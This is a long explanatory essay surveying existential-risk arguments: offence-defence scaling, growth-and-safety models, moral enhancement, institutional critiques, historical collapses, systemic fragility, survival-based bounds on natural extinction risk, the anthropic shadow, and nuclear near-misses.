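Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence can shift when both sides spend more. Some earlier writers described the balance as a fixed ratio, which seems to imply that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defences, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. But if the defender can only afford a wall along half its border, the wall is nearly useless, because the attacker can go round it. If both sides double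 their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the attacker has to break through it. Their real example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. They think it plausible that France would have done notably better in 1940 if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment first helps the attacker, who finds gaps in a thin defence, and later helps the defender, who starts to fill them. A simple calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, and on average there are

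100q(1 − q)

of these. When both sides are poor at searching and q is 10%, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 50% it has 25, and at 90% it is back to 9. A tool that makes everyone better at finding flaws could therefore make software less safe for a while and much safer afterwards.

However, the number doesn't reach zero until the search is perfect. At 99%, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw. A bank could tolerate that risk because it can recover from a theft, but the risk would be far too high if one break-in were enough to cause a catastrophe. Garfinkel and Dafoe also don't claim that the pattern is universal. They think it is unlikely to hold for missile defence, though it may hold for defence against drone swarms.

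Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, looks for reassurance in history, where death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend even though weapons have changed enormously over the centuries. O'Keefe objects, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offence and defence. Nuclear missiles seem to prove him right, since there is hardly any defence against a large attack with them, yet they have never killed anyone in war, because governments fear retaliation.

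### Drawing the antidote sooner

The same writer had earlier answered Bostrom in the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He grants for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, but assumes that each has an antidote, an earlier or later invention that makes it harmless. Cheap vaccines or better masks, for example, might be antidotes to bioterrorism. He concludes that people should draw many balls at once, and quickly.

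Simple arithmetic gives his argument limited support. If people draw one ball at a time from an urn of ten, in which one ball is black and another is its antidote, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes out before the antidote. If they draw five at a time, there is a 4 in 9 chance that the two come out together, so the chance of the black ball coming first drops to about 28%. Drawing faster also shortens the wait for the antidote, which helps if civilisation can survive for a while without it.

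One commenter replied that discovering an antidote isn't the same as having it in use everywhere. Someone may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while the protection has to work everywhere, all the time. Moderna, for example, designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but most people who got it had to wait until 2021. The essay's author answered that what matters is relative cost. Against a virus that costs $5 per infection, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be enough, and an invention that is too expensive to stop the virus doesn't count as an antidote. This answer defends the argument only by narrowing the definition of an antidote. Whether every dangerous technology has an antidote that is cheap enough is still an open question, and the essay just assumes that it does.

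### Economic growth and total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the argument about speed mathematically. In their simplest model, the annual risk of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the annual risk added up over all future time. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, and each level adds to X its annual risk multiplied by the years spent there. Moving through a level twice as fast halves the amount it adds. Faster progress may make the next decade more dangerous, but it can make up for that by reducing the number of dangerous years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this trade-off in a brief discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model.

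All this holds only if X is finite, which requires the annual risk to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain and a temporary speed-up makes no difference. A permanent halt to progress would make catastrophe certain, because it would keep the annual risk at its present level. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the annual risk, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

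The simple model gives no reason to expect that risk will fall. The main model does, by letting society pay for safety:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

- δ is the annual risk of existential catastrophe from human activity.
- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume.
- x is the share of A that society actually consumes. It gives up the rest, 1 − x, by paying for protection or by banning risky products.
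- α is how steeply risk rises with technology.
- β is how steeply risk falls when society consumes a smaller share.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall size of the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner run a simulation with α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. If society also halves x, consumption stays the same and the risk falls to half its original level, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. The risk falls only because β is larger than α. Otherwise society could not drive the risk to zero without also driving consumption to zero.

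Richer societies choose a lower x because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. To a poor family, 10% more income may mean enough food, while a rich family might spend it on a second car. The authors therefore call safety "a luxury". In the model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, and its risk rises as its technology advances. Past a certain level of wealth, it starts spending on safety and the risk falls. The authors call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. It offers an economic reason to believe in a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by lasting safety.

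Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and above 1 each doubling adds less than the one before. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. The simulation uses 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. With an annual risk that is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

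The simulation's details are less comforting. Under the paper's formula, the annual risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and over nine-tenths of the total risk comes after the peak. A century after society starts paying for safety, it must give up at least 70% of what it could consume. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, which is roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that serve several purposes. Even with those included, the share is still far below 70%.

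### When faster growth fails to help

Growth can raise total risk if it speeds up dangerous technology without speeding up protection. In one example, protection improves on a fixed timetable that would eventually make civilisation safe. Survival is possible at the original pace, but accelerating the dangerous technology enough makes catastrophe certain.

The result also changes if the danger comes from making discoveries and not from living with them. A reader in the forum discussion *Existential risk and economic growth* asked whether faster growth just means drawing Bostrom's balls sooner, with the same chance of a black one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by adding the speed of progress, Ȧ, to the equation:

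δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

Here ζ measures how steeply risk rises with the speed of progress. If ζ is 1 and society doesn't adjust its safety spending, going twice as fast doubles the annual risk but halves the years needed for the same progress, so total risk stays the same. If ζ is above 1, going faster raises total risk. Once society is paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), because faster progress prompts more protection. The authors warn that this result depends on measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, and doesn't apply to safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. When risk comes from discovery, stopping completely is the safest path.

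Aschenbrenner states the conclusion more strongly than these conditions allow, writing in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more careful in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which presents the newer version of the model. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high, though growth could still be too fast.

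### Whether society can buy safety in time

In the growth model, safety spending lowers the risk immediately, but real protection often needs research first, and nobody knows how long that research will take. A society could therefore be rich and willing to pay for safety, and still run out of time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem for a leading AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without slowing down so much that it loses its lead over a rival. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the research uses about 17 of the 30 months available. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy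 can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. The figures come from other people's judgements, and no one has measured how productive safety research is.

It might also be unwilling. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the growth model, in which risk came from consumption. He thinks the most worrying risks come from technology, so consuming less wouldn't necessarily make a society safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, which makes risk depend directly on technology, escapes this criticism, but it still has a single planner deciding for everyone. Wealth makes safety easier to afford, but a commenter in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they are afraid of being conquered, however rich they are.

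## The view that motives and institutions are the real danger

Some writers trace the danger to what people want and which of them decide what to build, rather than to cleverness or the species as a whole. Plutonium doesn't become a bomb until somebody makes it into one, and a government that spends its wealth on weapons because it fears conquest won't become safer just by growing richer.

### Small-group morals and modern weapons

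The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the case about motives in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, and then in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Their argument has three main premises:

- Human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care about family and neighbours, but much less about strangers or those who will live a century from now.
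- Harming is easier than helping. A driver could kill several people in a minute by ploughing into a crowd, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many lives so quickly.
- Science keeps increasing the harm that a few people can do, while human nature barely changes.

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu conclude that it would be dangerous to make people cleverer with drugs or genetic engineering, because faster science would give a morally corrupt minority better weapons. They call instead for moral enhancement, which means changing people's dispositions so that they behave better. This includes moral education, but they doubt that education is enough. They think altruism and the sense of fairness are partly biological, so drugs or genetic changes might strengthen them. Their book adds dangers that come from ordinary people, such as global warming. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work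 For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* (Andersson, 2014) points out that the book also lists liberal democracy as a threat. Voters who care little about distant strangers are unlikely to elect a government that asks them to make sacrifices for those strangers.

Moral enhancement is better suited to reducing global warming than to preventing terrorism. Bostrom puts the number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could at roughly 8,000. If 90% of the population took a treatment that worked on 90% of those who took it, about 1,500 would-be destroyers would remain, even if they were as willing to take it as everyone else. On Bostrom's assumption that each halving of the group cuts the risk by 5% or 10%, the danger from such attackers would fall by only about 12% to 24%. The same treatment could do far more to reduce emissions, because the damage comes from billions of people who each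 care slightly too little.

No such treatment exists. One early candidate was the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to make people more trusting in laboratory games. Later researchers had trouble repeating the result, and some found that oxytocin made people favour their own group, the bias Persson and Savulescu want to weaken.

The proposal also seems to undermine itself. According to Andersson's title, the moral defects that make enhancement desirable would also stop it from working. People who won't give up cheap petrol for the sake of future generations seem unlikely to let anyone alter their brains for the same reason. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replies to Persson and Savulescu that moral enhancement may depend on the faster science they fear. The philosopher John Harris objected that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay life-saving research, and Gordon and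 Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it could delay moral enhancement too. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two can be separated, since making someone think better partly involves aiming at certain moral goods.

Harris also worried about freedom. He thought doing right has little value for someone who can't do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answered that a kind person isn't less free than a cruel one just because cruelty doesn't tempt her. This is a good answer if the treatment only strengthens concern for others, but it doesn't settle who would control the treatment. In 2008 they suggested that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, like education, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. Some authority would then have to define good character for everyone, and a bad government might define it as obedience.

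### Who builds the dangerous technologies

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, blame a small number of organisations. They object to what they call technological determinism, the assumption that dangerous inventions arrive more or less by themselves and that people can only prepare for them. Bostrom, for example, has conjectured that if technological development doesn't cease, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. In a more sophisticated version, states and companies must adopt any powerful technology or lose to a rival that does.

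Cremer and Kemp answer with a case from early industrial history. Water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but steam won because factory owners could put the engines in towns, where many desperate people needed work. The example shows that the better machine doesn't always win, but it also fits the theory of competition rather well, since cheap labour gives a factory owner an advantage over rivals.

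The main "Agents of Doom", in their phrase, are military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states. These organisations often control the surveillance systems too. So a government that watched its whole population for potential mass murderers could miss the greatest danger, which might be in its own weapons laboratories. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp has worked, quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power".

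The history of nuclear weapons supports this claim. The United States was a democracy when it built the first atomic bombs, but its voters knew nothing about the project, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President. The bomb then concentrated power further by letting one person order an attack. President Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

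Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to judge which risks are worth taking, and ordinary people to approve the policies that follow. They argue that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that the public is often more cautious than its government. For example, surveys show little support for using nuclear weapons. In the published version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) apply the criticism to their own field. They see its dominant ideas as aligned with the interests of elites who are helping to create the risk.

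Greater public control probably would have made the nuclear arms race harder to start in secret. But the best-supported finding about democracy and war is that democracies rarely fight each other, which is little help against a rival dictatorship. Public caution can also be misplaced. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while still burning coal. And an assembly in one country has no power to close a laboratory in another.

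### What past collapses show

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) examines the effects of concentrated power over the past five thousand years. He prefers the word "Goliath" to "civilisation", and defines a Goliath as a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He thinks Goliaths create the conditions for their own collapse.

One of Kemp's cases is Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids above the Mississippi. About a thousand years ago it grew to between 10,000 and 15,000 people under a priestly ruling class that practised human sacrifice. A few decades later people began to leave, and within fifty years the population had halved. Just over a century after that, the site was empty. Rome lasted far longer and left many imitators, but Kemp describes it, too, as unequal and violent.

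He also uses a database of over 300 states, which lasted 326 years on average, while empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged only 155. If the risk were constant, a 326-year average would give a state about a 0.3% chance of ending in any one year, or 26% in a century. The risk of civilisational collapse would be lower, because Kemp says that most states ended without a societal collapse, which he defines as government, the economy and population all breaking down together. For example, after a state is conquered, its farmers can carry on as before and pay taxes to the new rulers.

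The risk may also change with a state's age. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, including Kemp, covers 324 premodern states and finds that the risk of ending rises for the first 200 years and then levels off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age, according to Resilience. Scheffer's co-author Tim Kohler, an archaeologist, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside the society.

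Inequality is an obvious candidate for the internal weakness, since Kemp defines Goliaths by their hierarchies, such as rich over poor and master over slave. But if every state in the sample was unequal, inequality alone doesn't explain why one Chinese dynasty lasted four years and the Byzantine Empire over a thousand. To blame inequality, we would need evidence that the more unequal states fell sooner, or a comparison with similar societies that had no rulers. That comparison is especially hard because the sample consists of states.

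The records are also poor. Kemp admits that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record, according to Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026). One reviewer in Book Marks' collection of reviews, *Goliath’s Curse*, says Kemp concedes that the first part of the book contains a lot of educated guesswork, and finds that his thesis later "begins to fray badly". Another reviewer thinks his prescriptions are too general.

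Kemp takes account of what the surviving sources leave out. The tomb inscription of Ankhtifi, an Egyptian governor, claims that hungry people ate their own children after the Old Kingdom fell, but archaeologists have found little evidence of mass death, and the tombs of ordinary people became richer. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and a decade later infant mortality was 24% lower. Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be much worse, partly because of nuclear weapons and partly because three grains supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. He may well be right, but the old cases can't establish it. Premodern states had no weapon that could kill people on every continent, so their history is better evidence that powerful states are prone to collapse than that such states will destroy the species.

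### Failure without an attacker

Some disasters happen without malice or weapons. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), starting with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, which made things worse. Perrow thought such accidents are bound to happen sometimes in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned for and are "tightly coupled", so that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can fail or mislead operators.

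Other researchers replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are also complex but have few serious accidents, because their crews train constantly and report mistakes. Good institutions can evidently keep some dangerous systems safe. But those crews learn from practice and small failures, and nobody can practice for the collapse of the world economy.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, applies a similar idea to that economy. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough for complete collapse is almost certain. In terms of Bostrom's urn, enough white and grey balls could bring civilisation down without a black one. His basic model is a system that needs every one of its n parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

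1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

If a system has 100 parts and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. If every part has an independent backup, the chance that some part and its backup both fail is about 1%. But if one failure in ten also disables the backup, perhaps because both depend on the same factory, that chance rises to about 10%.

Carmakers discovered a shared dependence of this kind in 2011. They had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the Japanese tsunami shut down. Manheim thinks companies will always spend too little on preventing such failures, because a company can lose no more than its own business, and society bears the rest of the losses. Moderate spending could make matters worse by making failures rare. Engineers would then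 keep adding new systems on top of the old ones, and by the time something big breaks, the older equipment and the people who knew how to use it may be gone.

This ends in collapse only if there is no simpler system to fall back on, the systems outgrow anyone's ability to repair them before they fail, and the failures spread or have a common cause. Manheim says he would be proved wrong if engineers started to favour robust designs in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that spare capacity was cheap, or if weak points became easy to find. Designers of computer networks have already shown that robust design is possible by planning for failures.

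His examples are far less serious than the end of civilisation, since a carmaker that runs out of one pigment can sell cars in another colour. Cremer and Kemp describe a more worrying possibility, in which governments mask much of global warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and then a war or a volcanic eruption stops the spraying for years. The masked warming would arrive very quickly, on top of the first disaster. So the danger is real, but "almost certain" is too strong, and "indefinitely" sets no deadline, a problem Bostrom's hypothesis shares.

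Manheim's argument also implies a limit to what moral enhancement could achieve. He says that neither more uniform motives nor preventive policing would reduce this risk. Engineers with good motives, for example, can still buy from the same factory as everyone else.

### When one person is enough

This view mostly adds to Bostrom's, since his vulnerable world hypothesis already makes the danger depend on policing, global governance and motives. They disagree more sharply about whether to trust governments. Bostrom would consider giving governments much more power if a sufficiently dangerous technology appeared, while Cremer and Kemp expect powerful governments to be among those who build it.

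The two views diverge when people can use a technology without an institution. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each had a 0.1% chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 0.9%. If a million people could each make an equally destructive weapon at home, each person's annual chance of using it would have to be about 9 in a billion to keep the total at 0.9%. That is over 100,000 times lower than each state's chance. Voters, courts and inspectors can make a government more careful, but nobody knows how to make a million individuals that reliable. Democratic control of states and firms would be almost useless against Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb.

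Kemp's side can reasonably reply that such technologies rarely start out in private hands. Sequencing the first human genome took a largely government-funded international project that cost roughly $3 billion, while a small laboratory can now sequence one for less than $1,000. Institutions therefore have the most influence early on, when only they can afford the work, and a more accountable institution might decide not to begin. Once the technology is cheap, Bostrom's worry applies. But even at the early stage, people can create something dangerous without greed or a hunger for power. The Australian researchers who made the deadly mousepox strain were only trying to control mice.

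| View | Cause of the danger | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled invention ends in disaster | Destructive technology arrives in a world that can't reliably restrain everyone | Risk rises as mass destruction gets cheaper, even if most people mean well | Cheap means of mass destruction spread for decades without new controls or an adequate defence, and no devastation follows |
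| Progress protects more than it endangers | People lack the knowledge or wealth to protect themselves | Defences catch up, and risk eventually falls as societies grow richer | Rich, inventive societies go decades without finding an affordable defence against a widespread weapon |
| Motives and institutions are the real danger | Narrow moral concern, unchecked power and badly managed systems | The same technology is much safer where institutions are accountable and careful | Careful and careless institutions have similar accident and war records, or lone individuals cause the worst disasters |

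## Natural hazards compared with man-made ones

The sources of man-made risk would matter much less if an asteroid or a volcano were likely to end the species first. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, but they have survived natural hazards for at least 200,000, which is long enough to put a limit on how dangerous those hazards can be.

### A limit from 200,000 years of survival

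*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of the species to limit how high the total risk from natural hazards could be. This method covers hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up the separate risks from asteroids, eruptions and so on would miss. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which the paper rounds to 200,000. It then calculates which extinction rates would make such a long survival very unlikely.

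Let μ be the yearly rate of extinction from all natural causes together, and suppose that it stays constant. The chance of surviving for t years is then

e^(−μt)

which for small rates is almost the same as (1 − μ)^t. If the rate were one in a million a year, humans would have had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At one in 20,000 a year, their chance would have been about 1 in 22,000.

The authors call this number the "relative likelihood" of a rate, because they compare it with the figure for a rate so low that survival is almost certain. Setting it to 0.1 gives

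μ = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 1 in 87,000 a year

and setting it to one in a million gives about 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century, these rates amount to about 0.1% and 0.7%. The authors have modest confidence that natural extinction risk is below the lower figure, and near certainty that it is below the higher one.

A relative likelihood is the chance of surviving so long if the rate were that high. Turning it into a probability that the rate is that high requires an opinion about which rates were plausible beforehand. Suppose someone considers only two possibilities, a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a rate of practically zero. If she starts out thinking them equally plausible, she will give the higher rate a 9% probability after accounting for the record of survival. If she starts out thinking the higher rate a hundred times more plausible, she will still give it 91%. The limit of 1 in 14,000 holds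 under a much wider range of starting opinions. Someone who began with hundred-to-one odds in favour of that rate would end up giving it a probability of only about 1 in 10,000.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the two limits become 1 in 870,000 and 1 in 140,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% and 0.07% a century. The genus is a more doubtful choice, though, because it has survived even though all but one of its species have died out.

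Other fossils point to similar rates. Estimates for mammals go as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The median survival time for humans' extinct relatives is about 970,000 years, corrected for gaps in the fossil record. Modern humans may be safer than most mammals because they live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are numerous.

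### Which natural hazards could cause extinction

The table combines figures from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues with those in a more recent review, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), *Extinction of the human species*. The chances per century follow from the average intervals.

| Hazard | Average time between events | Chance per century | Could it end the species? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 (1 in 120,000 for the coming century) | Unlikely |
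| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 | Possibly, especially near 10 km |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³ of material | 17,000 years (an older estimate was 1.1 million) | 1 in 170 (older estimate 1 in 11,000) | Very unlikely |
| Eruption the size of Toba, 74,000 years ago | 60,000 to 6 million years | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 | Unlikely |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 | Possibly |
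| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | Possibly |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million | Possibly |

The asteroid risk for the coming century is lower than the long-run average because astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre and worked out where they are going. The undiscovered 5% leave a risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is a twentieth of the original risk and close to the published figure. The risk has fallen in Bostrom's sense because people know more about the asteroids.

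An asteroid one kilometre wide might not cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years. The asteroid that wiped out the non-avian dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres wide. Ord thinks another impact that size would carry a high risk of human extinction, while other scholars expect some human populations to survive.

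Supereruptions are the only hazard in the table that comes close to the limits. The newer estimate, one every 17,000 years, is well above the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year but slightly below the most cautious limit, 1 in 14,000, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds even that one. If the estimate is right, humans have lived through about a dozen supereruptions, which is good evidence that they are rarely fatal to the species. People in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption in Indonesia, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time, which is evidence against some researchers' earlier view that Toba nearly wiped humans out. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause extinction.

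Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are more worrying. They probably played a significant role in three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they are very rare. So are stellar explosions close enough to destroy much of the ozone layer. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives an interval of 250 to 500 million years for either kind of explosion, which is even longer than the figures in the table. Every natural hazard that could plausibly end the species therefore has a probability well below 1 in 870,000 a year.

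Natural pandemics are missing from the table because their spread depends heavily on how people live and travel. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could by itself kill everyone. Such a disease would have to reach nearly every human community and kill or sterilise almost everyone it infected.

### Collapse has a much shorter record

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2023) objects that deep history reveals little about today's risk of a global catastrophe from natural hazards. He thinks pandemics, near-Earth objects and space weather could all pose large risks. A solar storm, for example, would have had little effect on hunter-gatherers, but it could damage the power grids that modern cities rely on. If a small asteroid exploded over a nuclear-armed country during a crisis, the government might mistake the explosion for an attack.

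His point is strongest for civilisational collapse. Hunters 100,000 years ago had no world economy to lose, so their survival is not evidence of whether an eruption could destroy one. The same formula gives a much weaker limit for civilisation. If civilisation began about 5,000 years ago, a relative likelihood of 0.1 limits the risk to 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century. The modern world economy is younger still, so its survival so far sets hardly any limit.

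Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can partly answer the objection as it applies to extinction. If a natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species each year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times more dangerous than it was for our ancestors (or 870 times, using the tightest limit). Most of that risk would come from modern conditions, but a government trying to prevent a pandemic would still have to deal with all of it.

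### The anthropic shadow

If an asteroid had wiped out the human species, nobody would be alive to find the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to observe. The problem resembles survivorship bias. A researcher who asks hundred-year-olds about their diet will miss everyone who died of a heart attack at fifty, whatever they ate.

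*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs had to fall within a narrow range of sizes to lead to modern humans. A much smaller impact might have left the dinosaurs dominant, and a much larger one might have killed the early mammals too. Any human who studied the impact was therefore bound to find that it was about the right size.

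The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. If intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, every observer will live on a planet that has lasted that long, even if something sterilises the average part of the universe every thousand years. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use the date the Earth formed instead of how long it has survived. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed rather late, so they conclude with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average.

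Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how far this effect could distort their own limit. They suppose that early humans had to reach a further stage, "observerhood", before they could study their own past. If observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, the limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at most, even if observerhood would normally take billions of years. The distortion is small because species in a dangerous world have little time to reach observerhood. If species typically died out after a thousand years, the few that reached it would mostly have done so within about a thousand years, so they would look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

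The distortion can be severe if observerhood takes a fixed time τ and can never come early. The relative likelihood then becomes

e^(−μ(t − τ))

so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 tell us anything about the rate. The authors find this implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year and observerhood took exactly 200,000 years, humans would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of getting here. (The authors give 1 in 200 million.) Anyone willing to believe in luck on that scale should also allow some chance that a species would develop science early. In parts of Africa, modern human behaviour such as making art and advanced tools appeared over 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe, so the timetable doesn't seem to have been rigid.

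Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the limit needs no correction, even in the fixed-time case. He imagines a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. She learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years and reasonably concludes that their natural extinction rate is low. A human who knows the same facts should agree with her. The only other thing he knows is that he is the human and not the Martian, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about natural hazards such as volcanoes.

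Why, then, does the anthropic shadow seem so convincing? Imagine a planet where an eruption happens in each period with probability p, and where each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life. After eleven periods life is still there, and geologists find traces of one eruption. Compare two possible values of p:

- If p is 1/2, the planet has survived with unusually few eruptions. But that is what survivors on such a planet should expect to see, because planets with more eruptions mostly died. Once we take survival for granted, the single eruption favours p = 1/2 over p = 1/11 by about 4 to 1. This is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues, whose own example has a true rate 5.5 times the observed one.
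- If p is 1/11, life was about 280 times more likely to survive all eleven periods in the first place. Survival is part of the evidence, so this has to count as well.

The combined evidence favours p = 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Treating the eruptions like coin tosses, with no allowance for the anthropic shadow, gives the same ratio.

Thomas finds the same mistake in the observerhood models. They take it for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, and ask only what the remaining years add. The full evidence is that humans have survived for t years and became observers during that time. If F(t) is the chance that a surviving species becomes an observer within t years, the likelihood of all this is

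F(t) × e^(−μt)

F(t) doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out when we compare one rate with another. The original limit is unchanged.

His argument is persuasive, but it depends on a disputed view about how to reason when your own existence is part of the evidence. Philosophers who hold other views might still correct the estimate. The dispute matters less than it seems to for the comparison with man-made risk, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the anthropic shadow and still got nearly the same limit in most of their models.

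### The nuclear record

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If we treat those 77 years like the 200,000 years of human survival, a relative likelihood of 0.1 gives an upper limit of about 3% a year on the risk of nuclear war, or one war every 33 years on average. That record is too short to be reassuring, so people who study this risk look at how close the two countries came to nuclear war.

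On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The destroyers' crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain thought war might already have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

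The most famous false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites appeared to show five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The signals had apparently come from sunlight reflecting off high clouds. A lot depended on Petrov's judgement, although if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it, and ground radar would have shown nothing.

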